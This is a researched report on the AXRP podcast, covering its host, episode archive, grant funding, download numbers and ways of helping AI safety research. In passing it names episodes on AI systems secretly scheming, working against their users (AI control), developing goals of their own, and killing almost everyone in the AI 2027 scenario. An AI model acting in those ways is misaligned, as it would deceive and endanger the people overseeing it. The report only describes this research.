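# AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast: its record, funding and value to AI safety research

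## What AXRP is and how it is meant to help

AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is an interview show about research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Its founder and host, the computer scientist Daniel Filan, pronounces the name "axe-urp". In a typical episode, he interviews one researcher for well over an hour about a piece of their work, covering its content, the motivation for it, and how it might make a catastrophe less likely. He launched the show in December 2020 and has since released about sixty episodes, all free.

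"X-risk" is short for existential risk. On the show's website, Filan defines an existential catastrophe as one "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". Human extinction is the clearest example, but the definition also includes outcomes that people survive but can never undo. An August 2025 episode of *AXRP*, for instance, was about whether AI could let a small group seize a large country and keep power permanently.

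Many of the guests do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. Filan wrote in *DanielFilan's Shortform Feed*, a page of brief notes on the discussion site LessWrong, that nobody knows how to make "super-smart computers that do our will". He said this was more than an engineering problem, because nobody has even a sense of what the design would be.

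A podcast is field-building, meaning work that helps a research field grow or function better, and does none of this research itself. Whether it succeeds depends on its theory of change, the steps by which a project is supposed to produce its intended effect. AXRP can only help through its audience. Somebody has to hear or read a conversation, then learn, decide or do something they otherwise would not have, and the research has to go better as a result.

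### The launch and the stated aim

When the show began, Filan was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He posted *Announcing AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment, and on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In a single short paragraph, he explained that he would interview a researcher about a paper they had written, "talking about the ideas in the paper and why they matter", and that transcripts would be available from the start.

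The first three guests were Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch. According to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021), all three were CHAI researchers, and so colleagues of the host.

The website's description added that the conversation would, with luck, bring out why the researcher wrote the paper and how the work could make an AI catastrophe less likely. That wording lasted for years. In a copy of the site from January 2026, Filan still talks with researchers "about their papers"; by June 2026 he had changed this to "about their research". The new wording better described what he was already doing, since by then he had recorded episodes on topics other than papers, such as AI journalism and the work of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and grantmaking organisation.

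Both versions describe what should happen in the conversation, but not who should listen or what listeners should do afterwards. Any account of how AXRP helps therefore has to draw on Filan's scattered remarks elsewhere and on what the format seems suited to.

### Filan's other jobs

AXRP has always been a side project. Filan finished his doctorate in 2024 and worked as a Senior Research Manager at MATS, a training programme that pairs people who want to do AI safety research with established mentors. He then went to METR, which measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. In February 2026 METR's *Daniel Filan* page listed him on the technical staff, working on risk assessment. By June METR had changed the entry to "no longer affiliated", without naming a later employer.

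The show has followed Filan from one employer to the next, so its survival depends more on his spare time than on any institution's budget. His workplaces have also overlapped with his guest list, most clearly with the CHAI trio. In January 2026 he published an interview with David Rein of METR, and about a month later METR's site listed Filan as staff. An interviewer who knows the work closely can ask better questions, but he may also find it harder to press a colleague, and listeners can't easily tell which effect is stronger.

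### Making an episode

Filan prepares notes before each interview and takes more during it. Listeners who pay $5 a month can see both sets, according to AXRP's *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications* (2024). The interviews have a median length of one hour and 47 minutes, according to the directory Play Podcasts.

The episode with Rein shows what fills that time. METR's "time horizon" measures AI ability by the length of tasks, using how long a task takes a person as a gauge of its difficulty. In *47*, Filan (2026) asked Rein whether length is a good stand-in for difficulty, whether progress is faster than exponential, whether the gains come only from spending more to run the models, and what the estimates cost to produce. They debated how realistic the tests need to be, with a digression on the book *Inventing Temperature*, and finished with open questions. A published paper would cover some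 of this, but it would be less likely to dwell on why METR chose to measure capabilities at all, which got its own segment.

Filan's notes on LessWrong include technical advice for would-be podcasters. The advice is not a record of his own practice, though he mentions his own tools and offers to share the name of the editor he pays. He recommends a microphone costing about $100, a service that records both speakers, wired headphones and a room without echo. He also recommends light editing, because trying to remove every "um" and "ah" takes far too long. For a transcript, the podcaster uploads the edited audio to a paid service at roughly $1 a minute, then listens to the whole episode again and corrects the mistakes. For an AXRP episode of median length, the first draft would cost a little over $100, and correcting it would take at least an hour and three-quarters.

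Filan has had help with this work for most of the show's life. Finan Adamson edited the podcast from February 2021 to February 2022 and stayed on as audio consultant. Jack Garrett worked on editing from March 2022 to October 2024 and also wrote the opening and closing music. Kate Brunotts took over as editor in October 2024. Amber Dawn Ace has helped with transcription since August 2022.

The full transcripts are on axrp.net, with a list of topics and time stamps, and Filan also posts them on LessWrong. LessWrong's *AXRP* page lists estimated reading times of 65 minutes for the interview with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil on suing AI companies, and 107 minutes for the one with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users. Most of the transcripts also appear on the AI Alignment Forum's *AXRP* page,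 but LessWrong shows no cross-posting for, for example, the interview with Alan Chan on infrastructure for AI agents. A written version matters more for this show than for most, because someone who wants only the ten minutes on a particular objection can find them and quote the guest accurately.

### Three routes from a conversation to lower risk

Such a show could do good in at least three ways. It could bring people into the field (recruitment), help newcomers understand existing work (learning), or tell working researchers what their peers are doing and why (informing). One episode might do all three, but each depends on reaching different listeners and would have to be judged on different evidence.

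**Recruitment.** The best evidence from Filan himself that AXRP serves this purpose is a 2024 announcement, in which he told listeners that MATS was taking applications until October 6 and named five past guests who could mentor them: Alex Turner, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger, Scott Emmons and Stephen Casper. He said he was "not totally neutral" because he worked for MATS, but that it was not paying him to advertise. A year earlier, in AXRP's *Some announcements* (2023), he had asked listeners to fill in a survey so he could learn where they were "at career-wise". Filan evidently thought that some of them might be ready to move into the field. Neither the launch post nor the website mentions recruitment as a purpose, though, so it looks more like a use he found for the audience later.

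Showing that recruitment works would require finding people who joined the field and who, without the podcast, would have joined later or not at all. The second condition is hard to establish. Adam Gleave, AXRP's first guest, was by 2021 a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, he said of its grants to PhD students that the fund rarely changed anyone's career path outright and more often just sped up their entry into a PhD programme. The same doubt applies more strongly to a podcast, since anyone who listens to 107 minutes on AI control was probably interested already. A programme like MATS could partly address this doubt by asking applicants, while the decision was still fresh, what had prompted them to apply and whether they would have done so anyway.

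**Learning.** This route is for people who have already decided to take the subject seriously and now have many papers to read. In the same grant report, Gleave guessed that PhD students who trained in a safety-focused lab would save between six months and a year that they would otherwise spend, after graduating, on reading the literature and clarifying their thinking. He also praised "research distillation", the work of explaining and organising existing results, which he said universities and big AI companies under-reward. He was less sure how much distillation was needed in 2021, when the field was still small, but he expected the need to grow with the field.

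AXRP's stated aim fits this route well, since newcomers are the people most likely to be missing the reasons behind a paper. Filan has also said that he values "more easily digestible discussion" of alignment ideas, but he was describing a podcast he wanted somebody else to make, which would follow an introductory course week by week. The remark is therefore better evidence of his tastes than of what AXRP offers. If anything, it suggests he thought beginners needed something that his own show was not providing.

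Asya Bergal, who chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, gave a more direct argument when she explained a small grant to AXRP for editing, transcription and recording space. She had found that researchers' talks could help her understand their work better than their papers did, and she believed that at least one AXRP listener had found the same. This is thin support because it rests on one listener and one funder's experience, which was mostly of talks and not of this podcast. It would not be hard to test the claim properly by giving one group of newcomers a paper and another group the paper and the episode, then asking both to explain the method and its main weakness. Weaker evidence would be teachers assigning episodes in their courses, or listeners naming an idea that they understood from the interview after failing to get it from the paper.

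**Informing.** Researchers in a fast-moving field cannot read everything, and papers leave things out. Bergal's other reason for the grant was that informal conversation can reveal the motivations behind research, and how confident its author is in the conclusions, better than published work does. This is useful to specialists as well as beginners, because a researcher deciding whether to build on a result would like to know which part its author privately worries about. Filan seeks the same information when he promises to ask why a paper "has been written", and he posts transcripts on the Alignment Forum, where researchers already talk to one another.

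Notes by Filan, the host, show him using his guests' work. When he sketched how alignment research ought to proceed, he cited Stephen Casper's writing on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and Jason Gross's work on compact proofs as examples of how to hold interpretability tools to a useful standard. When he drafted a case for making AI companies liable for near-disasters, he cited Weil. All three have been on the show. This is weaker evidence for the podcast's value than it seems, since he may well have invited them because he already admired their work. Better evidence would be another researcher citing an episode for something the guest's paper does not contain, or dropping an experiment, starting one, or writing to a guest because of what they heard.

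Raw audience figures cannot separate these routes, since a download by a curious student counts the same as one by a researcher at a leading laboratory. Austin and Abramovitch tried to address part of this problem for video in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* by weighting each minute of attention for who is watching and how well the message comes across. Their measure still covers only attention, while all three routes depend on what happens afterwards.

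In AXRP's *Supporting the podcast*, Filan asks for feedback because the listener base is small enough for one person's comments to be informative, and he says that donations let him and his funders know whether people are getting value from the show. Donations are decent evidence that somebody is grateful, but they don't show whether the donor changed careers, finally understood a paper, or just enjoyed the conversation. It is also hard to judge the show by its small audience alone. A small audience would be a poor result for a show meant to reach the public, but for one that informs researchers, a few hundred of the right listeners could be a large part of everyone it needs to reach.

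## The published archive: what was covered and how often

By August 2026, Filan had published 59 AXRP interviews with 57 different people. Of the 62 posts listed on his website in June, 58 were interviews and four were announcements about things like a merchandise store and a listener survey. He added the 59th interview, with the AI forecaster Eli Lifland, in early August.

The Lifland interview is number 50, but there are 59 episodes because Filan used 38.0 to 38.8 for nine short interviews, with no plain episode 38, and 7.5 for an extra interview with Ajeya Cotra about forecasting when AI will transform the world. He may have recorded a tenth short interview. The directory Podfriend has a 20-minute conversation from December 2024, numbered 38.4, with Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. On Filan's website, 38.4 is an interview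 with a different guest. The Barnett conversation is also missing from an October 2025 list of episodes on Podm8, another directory. Filan seems to have withdrawn it, so it is not among the 59.

| Year | Interviews | Of which short (38.0–38.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 (December only) | 3 | 0 |
| 2021 | 10 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 8 | 0 |
| 2024 | 16 | 4 |
| 2025 | 12 | 5 |
| 2026 (to early September) | 4 | 0 |

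### Pace and length

Filan tends to release several episodes close together and then none for months. Between January 2022 and August 2026, only 31 of the 56 months had a new interview. In 2024, his busiest year, he published nothing until April 11 and then put out five interviews in less than four weeks. The directories Play Podcasts and Rephonic both label the show "monthly", which is nearly right as an average, since 59 interviews in under six years comes to about one every five weeks.

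AXRP has gone more than four months without a new episode at least four times: from September 2022 to February 2023, from November 2023 to April 2024, from August 2025 to January 2026, and from February to August 2026. The last gap was the longest, at five and a half months. During the first, Filan launched a second podcast, The Filan Cabinet, to interview "whoever I want about whatever I want". On September 7, 2026, the Lifland interview was still the newest episode on radio.at. Given this history, a few months without an episode are weak evidence that the show has ended.

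Play Podcasts' median length of one hour and 47 minutes is based on everything in the feed, including announcements that last a minute or two. The 37 full-length interviews published since the start of 2022 have a median length of two hours and five minutes. The longest, with Neel Nanda in February 2023, is three hours and 52 minutes, and three others are longer than three hours. The shortest, with Daniel Ziegler in August 2022, is one hour.

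Interview lengths vary so much that counting interviews can mislead. Filan published three-quarters as many interviews in 2025 as in 2024, but less than two-thirds as many hours of conversation (about 17, compared with 27). In 2022, he published fewer than nine hours.

### From theories of agents to property law

Many of the early guests worked on abstract models of how an AI might learn, reason or deal with people. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy explained infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to be exactly right. Dylan Hadfield-Menell discussed assistance games, in which an AI tries to help a person while learning what that person's goals are. Some early episodes covered experimental work, such as Adam Gleave's on adversarial policies, which beat a trained game-playing AI by confusing it, without necessarily playing well.

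Four of the first nine interviews were with past or present members of Filan's own research group, CHAI. Three were with the CHAI researchers who opened the show. The fourth was with Hadfield-Menell, a former CHAI student who had become a professor at MIT, according to CHAI's *Two New AXRP Episodes* (2021).

From 2023, more guests studied existing systems. Nanda's long interview was about interpretability, and three months later Filan asked Stephen Casper how to tell whether interpretability tools were any good. Casper had helped build a test in which researchers plant hidden faults in a network and see whether the tools can find them. In July 2024, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, talked about testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

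None of the first 26 interviews was mainly about law or policy, but about eight of the 33 since then have been, starting with Elizabeth Seger on AI governance in November 2023. In 2024, Gabriel Weil discussed his proposal for suing AI companies. In June 2025, Peter Salib argued that AIs would be less likely to attack people if they could make contracts, own property and go to court. Tom Davidson's episode on AI-enabled coups came out that August. In February 2026, Guive Assadi made a case related to Salib's, arguing that AIs which relied on the property system would not want to undermine it by robbing or killing humans. He and Filan spent part of the interview on a historical case that is awkward for this argument, the British settlers and the Tasmanians.

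The newer subjects did not replace the older ones. Caspar Oesterheld's February 2026 interview, about how programs should play games when they can read each other's source code, is as theoretical as anything from the first year. The podcast had also covered forecasting almost from the start, in the Cotra interview and in one with Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts. In *10*, Filan (2021) asked Grace about a survey of AI experts on when machines would outperform people.

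Four guests have returned for a second full interview, and the interviews with two of them show how the field changed. In 2021, Evan Hubinger discussed a theoretical argument that training could produce an AI with goals of its own. When he returned in December 2024, he was at Anthropic, deliberately building misaligned models to study how misalignment arises and whether further training removes it. Barnes first appeared in 2021 to discuss debate, a proposal to supervise AI by having systems argue against each other, and returned as METR's head of research. The other two guests stayed closer to their original subjects. Kosoy's second interview (Filan, 2022, *14*) was about an extension of infra-Bayesianism, and both of Oesterheld's were about cooperation between AIs.

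Filan still had work ties to some of his guests after he left CHAI. He worked for MATS when he interviewed Hubinger the second time, and about two months earlier he had advertised Hubinger as a MATS mentor. But no single employer explains the whole guest list, which also includes law professors, a quantum computing theorist and a journalist.

### What an interview can add to a paper

The most mathematical episodes are a hard test of the audio format because listeners can't see the symbols. In episode 9, Filan (2021) interviewed Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, about finite factored sets, a way of describing which facts depend on which others and which come first.

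The usual tool for this is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, an approach associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Garrabrant thought it handled predictions badly. Filan gave the example of playing the board game Go, where his prediction of what will follow affects his move, and the move affects what follows. If the prediction also depends on what really happens, the arrows form a loop, which Pearl's diagrams do not allow. Garrabrant hoped to avoid many such loops by separating the rough prediction from the detailed outcome, with the rough version never coming later than the detailed one.

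Garrabrant's theory starts with a set of possibilities and a list of questions about them. Each question sorts the possibilities into groups. The list is a factorisation if every combination of answers fits exactly one possibility, and the questions are then its factors. Filan suggested picturing a graph. Asking for the x-coordinate sorts the points into vertical lines, and asking for the y-coordinate sorts them into horizontal lines. Every vertical line crosses every horizontal line at exactly one point, so the two questions are a factorisation of the plane. Filan noted that the plane has infinitely many points, while the theory covers only finite sets. Garrabrant's finite example was the 32 strings of five binary digits, with one question for each digit.

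The same picture helps with orthogonality, Garrabrant's term for two questions that depend on no common factor. Filan said that he could read the definition and "still not really know how to think about it". Whether a point is left or right of the vertical axis depends only on x, and whether it is above or below the horizontal axis depends only on y, so the two questions are orthogonal, and changing the answer to one need not affect the other. "Is the point in the top-right quarter?" depends on both coordinates, so it is orthogonal to neither. Garrabrant also uses factors to define an order in time. One question comes before another if the second depends on all the factors that the first does and some more, so left-or-right comes before top-right-quarter.

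The definitions were available without the interview. Garrabrant's paper was not yet out, but he told Filan that the transcript of a talk he had already given, *Finite Factored Sets*, stated everything he found important. Filan warned at the start that the episode assumed more background than usual and recommended watching or reading an introduction first. The interview adds a picture that a newcomer can hold in mind, which Garrabrant called "a great example", and a frank discussion of where the theory stops working.

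Filan asked why the sets had to be finite. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. He answered with the example of infinite strings of 0s and 1s, where each digit is a factor. Two questions about such a string are "is every digit 0?" and "is every digit 1?" If the digits are independent, the answer to at least one of these is yes with probability zero, so the two questions are independent. But both depend on every digit, so they are not orthogonal, and the theorem fails.

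Garrabrant also acknowledged what he had not worked out. When Filan questioned whether the outcome determines a prediction, given that guesses can be wrong, Garrabrant agreed and said he was "dancing around my true crux" with Pearl's approach. He conceded that his theory treats a probability of exactly one half as a special coincidence, though people use such probabilities all the time. Filan pointed out that the problem was larger, because the theory would rule out every probability a computer could output.

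According to the time stamps in AXRP's *9* (2021), Garrabrant spent about 18 minutes on how he does research, which papers rarely describe. The segment on existential risk and embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) took less than ten minutes, which is not much for a show whose stated aim is to explain how the work might prevent a catastrophe.

The Lifland interview is easier to follow and has similar admissions. It covers *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The scenario has two endings, one where AI kills almost everyone and one where a short slowdown averts this. In episode *50*, Filan (2026) asked why there were two. Lifland said that the team had tried for a while to write a good ending that did not rely on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not make one seem realistic. He also said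 that the lead author's median forecast had moved later by the time they published. Both points affect how much weight to give the scenario. But the interview came out more than a year after *AI 2027*, so many of the people it could have helped had probably made up their minds.

### The nine short interviews

Filan released the nine interviews in the 38 series between November 2024 and March 2025. He recorded the first at the Bay Area Alignment Workshop, run by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, and his notes for all nine link to the workshop. The interviews range from 15 minutes, with Joel Lehman on positive visions of AI, to 27 minutes, with Adrià Garriga-Alonso on detecting whether an AI is secretly scheming. They total three and a quarter hours, less than the Nanda interview alone.

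The two formats can be compared on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn, because Filan covered it in both. In May 2024, he and Daniel Murfet spent two and a half hours discussing what the theory is, how it compares with other theories of deep learning, whether it might speed up dangerous progress in AI, and which problems were still open. Six months later, he talked with Jesse Hoogland for 18 minutes. Hoogland introduced his research organisation, Timaeus, and described one new measurement technique and what researchers had found with it inside a language model. A listener could learn that the work exists and roughly what it does, but there was little time for objections.

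The short format let Filan publish more often and speak to people whose work might not have filled a two-hour interview. He has not used it since March 2025.

### The archive as a record

The transcripts on LessWrong don't include the Cotra interview, so Filan's site is the fuller record. The site also links to a game, "Guess That AXRP", in which players try to identify an episode from a random sentence.

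The episode notes also refer to other episodes. In his notes for a 2022 interview with Geoffrey Irving, Filan directs anyone who needs an introduction to debate to Barnes's first appearance. The notes for Assadi's episode link to Salib's, and those for Lifland's link to Assadi's. Filan also publishes corrections. In a note beside his 2026 interview, Oesterheld says that, as he now understands the question put to him two hours in, "my answer is wrong". Researchers can look up and quote what Hubinger or Barnes thought in 2021, which would be difficult if the two had only given their views at a workshop.

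It is much harder to tell from the archive whether anybody has used it this way. LessWrong's *finite factored sets* page includes the Garrabrant interview alongside later work by Matthias G. Mayer. In 2023, Mayer posted a version of Garrabrant's main theorem for what he called measurable factor spaces. Garrabrant had said in the interview that he hoped to extend the theory beyond finite sets but had not yet done it. Mayer may have heard him say so, or he may have started from the talk or the paper without ever listening to the podcast.

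## Who paid for AXRP, and why

AXRP interviews have always been free, so Filan has needed money from other sources. The known grants to the show total about $76,000, all but $2,200 from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | LTFF | $5,280 | Editing, transcription, recording space | No episode count given |
| January 2022 to April 2023 (exact date not given) | LTFF | $23,544 | 12 episodes | $1,962 |
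| Second half of 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $2,200 | Not stated | No episode count given |
| April 2024 | LTFF | $44,802 (reported) | 18 episodes | $2,489 |

The 2021 figure is from the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, and the 12-episode grant is listed in *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The 2024 figures are less certain because they do not come from one of the fund's payout reports, which often give a manager's reasons for a grant as well as the amount.

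The Lightspeed money appears in a table from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and other donors on grants. The grant is labelled only "Filan AI Risk Podcast", but this is almost certainly AXRP, whose support page lists Lightspeed as a past funder. Tallinn provided the money in two instalments, of $1,200 and $1,000. Only two Lightspeed grants in the table are smaller.

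### What the money bought

In 2021, Filan requested no money for his own work. He had already launched AXRP without a grant, and his first editor started about two months before the fund paid out. But the grant may have let him maintain a quality of sound and transcripts that he could not have afforded for long on his own.

The 12-episode grant also covered Filan's time, along with hosting, editing and transcription. Bergal did not break down the $23,544. A machine-generated first draft of a transcript costs about $100, so most of the $1,962 per episode probably went to Filan and the people who helped him. If the 2024 figures are right, the cost per episode later rose by about 27%. Inflation, more expensive editing or better pay for Filan could each explain some of the increase.

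These sums can be compared with what funders would pay for research. In the LTFF's May 2021 report, Adam Gleave wrote that when valuing grants that free up researchers' time, he would be "very excited" to buy an extra hour from a typical junior AI safety researcher for $50, would still slightly favour it at $100, and would lean against it at $200. At $50 to $100 an hour, $1,962 buys between 20 and 39 hours. An episode would match that if it saved about 40 such researchers an hour each at the $50 rate, or half an hour each at the $100 rate.

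This seems achievable for an interview that replaces a slow first reading of a difficult paper. It is much less likely if most listeners would never have opened the paper, because the episode then takes two hours without saving them any time. The comparison also leaves out the research that Filan, a trained alignment researcher, might otherwise have done in some of the hours he spent on the show. That research is still lost if a grant pays him for those hours.

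### What persuaded the funders

Bergal wrote the public explanations for the two earlier grants. In 2021, she had listened to or read several episodes, and thought Filan asked good questions and got researchers to talk about interesting parts of their work. Her other reasons were the advantages of informal talk over papers. Her example of a talk that had helped her came from outside AXRP, and was by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, about his paper on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve with size, data and computing power. She thought conversation had less of an advantage over blog posts, which are already informal.

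Filan had also told Bergal that AXRP was getting 200 to 400 downloads per episode by early March 2021. An online guide suggested that this put it somewhere in the top 10% to 25% of podcasts, but Bergal called that "a pretty dubious measure of podcast performance" and thought it was too early to tell how well the show would do. She decided that the downloads, along with anecdotes from people who had benefited from the show, were enough.

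That is a low standard of proof, but the $5,280 request was small, about 0.3% of the money in that round. In the same report, Evan Hubinger, a guest manager at the fund, wrote that a lower standard applied to two other small grants than to similar but larger ones, though he added that this had not been a major consideration for him.

The 12-episode grant was more than four times as large as the earlier one, and by then there was more evidence to examine, including survey data in Filan's application on how people rated AXRP against other alignment resources. Bergal wrote that she "didn't look at this closely" because she already had a reasonably strong prior towards funding the show, and she repeated her 2021 reasons almost word for word. Her brief review may have been sensible, since the fund was receiving 69 applications a month in 2022. But both grants therefore rest on the same judgement,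 and the later one doesn't show that AXRP had achieved what the fund hoped for when it made the first.

Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, gave a more specific reason to value the show while explaining a different grant. Bergal and colleagues include his account of a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy, whose theoretical research he found hard to assess because it was technically dense and he had not found anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He had heard that her AXRP interview was a better introduction than the earlier material, but Filan had not yet published it when Habryka was deciding on the grant.

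This is second-hand, but it is specific about the interview, the difficult subject and the improvement on what came before. It also suggests that AXRP, besides recruiting, teaching and informing researchers, can help grantmakers, who often have to judge work outside their own speciality. Kosoy's grant was larger than all the known grants to AXRP together, so an interview that improved even one such funding decision could be worth far more than it cost to produce.

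Habryka endorsed AXRP most clearly in June 2023, when his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightspeed Grants. To show applicants what he was looking for, he listed seven past grants he considered especially good. The $23,544 for AXRP was listed first. Others were much larger, including $316,000 for the MATS training programme and $524,000 for the organisation that became FAR.AI.

Lightspeed then gave AXRP only $2,200, although Lightspeed had invited requests of $5,000 or more. Habryka did not choose the amount himself; an algorithm set it using evaluators' estimates of how valuable each project would be at different levels of funding. The evaluators may have thought less of AXRP than Habryka did, or they may have thought it was good but already had most of the money it needed.

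### How much a grant proves

The LTFF became more selective after it first funded AXRP. It raised its standard at the end of 2022 because less money was available for the projects it supports. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. Excluding applications it rejected at first glance, the fund accepted half of those it considered between January 2022 and April 2023. According to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, it accepted 23.7% over the next 11 months, which ended just before the reported 18-episode grant.

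That grant is therefore better evidence of regard for AXRP than the earlier two. The report gives no exact date for the 12-episode grant, so it may have come before or after the fund raised its standard. Even in 2024, though, Filan probably had better odds than the average applicant, because he was asking for a modest sum to continue a project the fund had already paid for twice, and the managers could check that he had released the episodes.

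How well the managers knew Filan also matters. When he first applied, the LTFF's regular managers were Bergal, Habryka and Gleave. Gleave was a past guest on the podcast and Filan's colleague at CHAI. According to the May 2021 report, neither Gleave nor Habryka took part in the vote or the final discussion. That left Bergal and up to three guest managers, Daniel Eth, Ozzie Gooen and Hubinger.

Filan had interviewed Hubinger early in 2021, but the recusal note does not mention Hubinger, so he was apparently free to vote. Elsewhere in the report, Hubinger named Filan as one of the good alignment researchers CHAI had produced. Hubinger recused himself from a grant to Adam Shimi, whom he was mentoring, and Gleave recused himself from one to CHAI. The managers seem to have treated a close working relationship as a conflict of interest, but not a podcast appearance. This is defensible, since a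 guest has little to gain from a grant to the show, but one of at most four possible voters had been a guest and thought highly of the host.

There is no recusal note for the 12-episode grant. Gleave and Hubinger were both still co-writing the fund's reports in December 2021, when it covered its grants from the second half of that year (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021). By mid-2023, neither was on its list of managers. Either could have left before or after the grant was decided. The overlap has also occurred in the other order, as Eli Lifland helped write the fund's report on 2023 and early 2024 before becoming an AXRP guest in 2026.

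The funders also had close ties to one another. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and also employed Bergal, though she stressed that her views were her own. Tallinn paid for the Lightspeed grant, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 table lists him as giving about $760,000 to the LTFF. AXRP's two institutional backers therefore shared a donor, and Habryka was a manager at both.

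These donors also pay for much of the research that AXRP covers. The LTFF has funded Kosoy and Alex Turner, both past AXRP guests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list includes grants from Tallinn to METR, the singular learning theory group Timaeus, and the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. People this close to the field are well placed to judge whether Filan asks good questions, but they are also likely to value a show about work they already support. A grant from a university or a general science-communication fund would be better evidence of how people outside this circle see AXRP.

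### Small donations

Filan has also tried to raise money from listeners. He ran a store that sold laptop stickers, T-shirts, sweaters and, in the United States, jigsaw puzzles. In June 2023, he announced on AXRP that the store would close within a week, and pointed listeners to Patreon for monthly payments and Ko-fi for one-off gifts. Patrons who gave $20 a month could see his episode notes, and he later lowered that price to $5. Those who gave $50 a month had a chance of hearing him thank them by name. He described that chance as "currently very high", which suggests that few people gave that much.

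He had reasons besides the money for requesting donations. In the June 2023 announcement, he said that they helped him decide "how much time I should spend" on the show. On AXRP's support page, he adds that they make its funding more varied. Donations are in one way better evidence of the show's value than grants, because a listener who donates has usually heard the show, while a fund manager may have sampled only a few episodes. But donations also depend on what listeners can afford, so a student who learned a great deal from AXRP might give nothing.

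Donations would have to grow a lot to replace the grants. About ten interviews a year at $2,489 each would require roughly $25,000. Before Patreon's fees, that would take more than 400 patrons giving $5 a month, which is more people than downloaded a typical episode in early 2021.

### Reliance on one fund and one host

Filan had good reason to want more varied funding. In July 2023, the LTFF had just under $1 million in reserve, after spending an average of about $1 million a month that spring. It had put on hold the lowest-rated 40% or so of the grants that met its standard. It recovered enough to keep making grants, but has since closed, and its parent organisation has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Filan could apply to the new fund, but it has different priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for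 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not include AXRP, though he may not have applied.

If the reported 2024 grant paid for the next 18 interviews, Filan had published them all by January 20, 2025, counting the short ones, or by August 2025, counting only full-length ones. The two long gaps in the schedule since then could be explained equally well by the grant money running out or by Filan being busy changing jobs.

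AXRP's funding was never enough to make the podcast a full-time job. Even at its highest, about $25,000 a year, it would have had to cover editing, transcription and hosting before Filan paid himself anything. A new grant of similar size could pay for an editor, but Filan would still have to earn most of his living elsewhere and find time to prepare and record the interviews.

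## Who listens, and what they say they gained

In 2023, the average AXRP episode got 1,768 downloads in its first 30 days. Filan gave this figure, and comparable ones for the two previous years, in *Will any AXRP episode released in 2024 get >10,000 downloads*, a question on the play-money forecasting site Manifold. He counted downloads using the Interactive Advertising Bureau's standard, which is meant to filter out spam.

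| Year | Average downloads in first 30 days | Most-downloaded episode | Interviews | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 416 | 881 | 10 | 4,200 |
| 2022 | 780 | 909 | 6 | 4,700 |
| 2023 | 1,768 | 3,524 | 8 | 14,100 |

The last column is the average multiplied by the number of interviews, which assumes that Filan left announcements out of his averages. In 2022, the average nearly doubled but the total rose by only about an eighth, because he released fewer interviews. The growth in 2023 was more substantial and did not depend on that year's most popular interview, since the other seven averaged about 1,500.

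The last interview of 2021, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, got 881 downloads, and no other that year got more than 478. Without the Christiano interview, the average would have been about 364.

Filan seems to have followed these numbers closely. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of his forecasting questions, includes two from 2023 on whether a new episode would pass 2,000 and 3,000 downloads. One episode passed both thresholds. His threshold for 2024 was 10,000, nearly three times the previous record, although this time he counted downloads up to the end of the year.

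Most podcasts have far fewer listeners than AXRP. Among podcasts hosted on Buzzsprout in 2023, a show needed 405 downloads in an episode's first seven days to rank in the top 10%, and 975 to rank in the top 5%. AXRP would have made the top 10% if at least 23% of its 30-day downloads came in the first week, and the top 5% if at least 55% did. But a show needed only 30 downloads to rank in the top half, so a high rank partly reflects how many podcasts have almost no audience.

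A better comparison is the show that received these Buzzsprout figures, the Arthroscopy Podcast, which covers joint surgery research for surgical specialists. Its 47 episodes from 2023 got about 74,000 downloads in its five biggest countries, or nearly 1,600 per episode. Those downloads could have come at any time in the year, while AXRP's came within a month. AXRP's audience per episode was therefore at least similar in size, but AXRP released about a sixth as many episodes.

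Download counts can overstate the audience, because many podcast apps fetch new episodes automatically and some subscribers never play them. They can also understate it, because they leave out people who watch on YouTube or read the transcript, and Filan's 30-day window excludes anyone who finds an interview later. Later listeners matter for a show with a large archive, since someone who starts studying singular learning theory in 2026 may start with an interview from 2024. By 2025, Filan was also paying attention to video, and asked Manifold users how many YouTube views his most popular video of the year would get.

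### Asking the audience

In June 2023, AXRP surveyed its listeners about their careers. The survey had three required questions, all multiple choice. Listeners' career stages would help show which of the three routes to impact was plausible, since people already working on alignment can't be recruited to it. Filan also hoped to learn how the podcast could serve listeners better.

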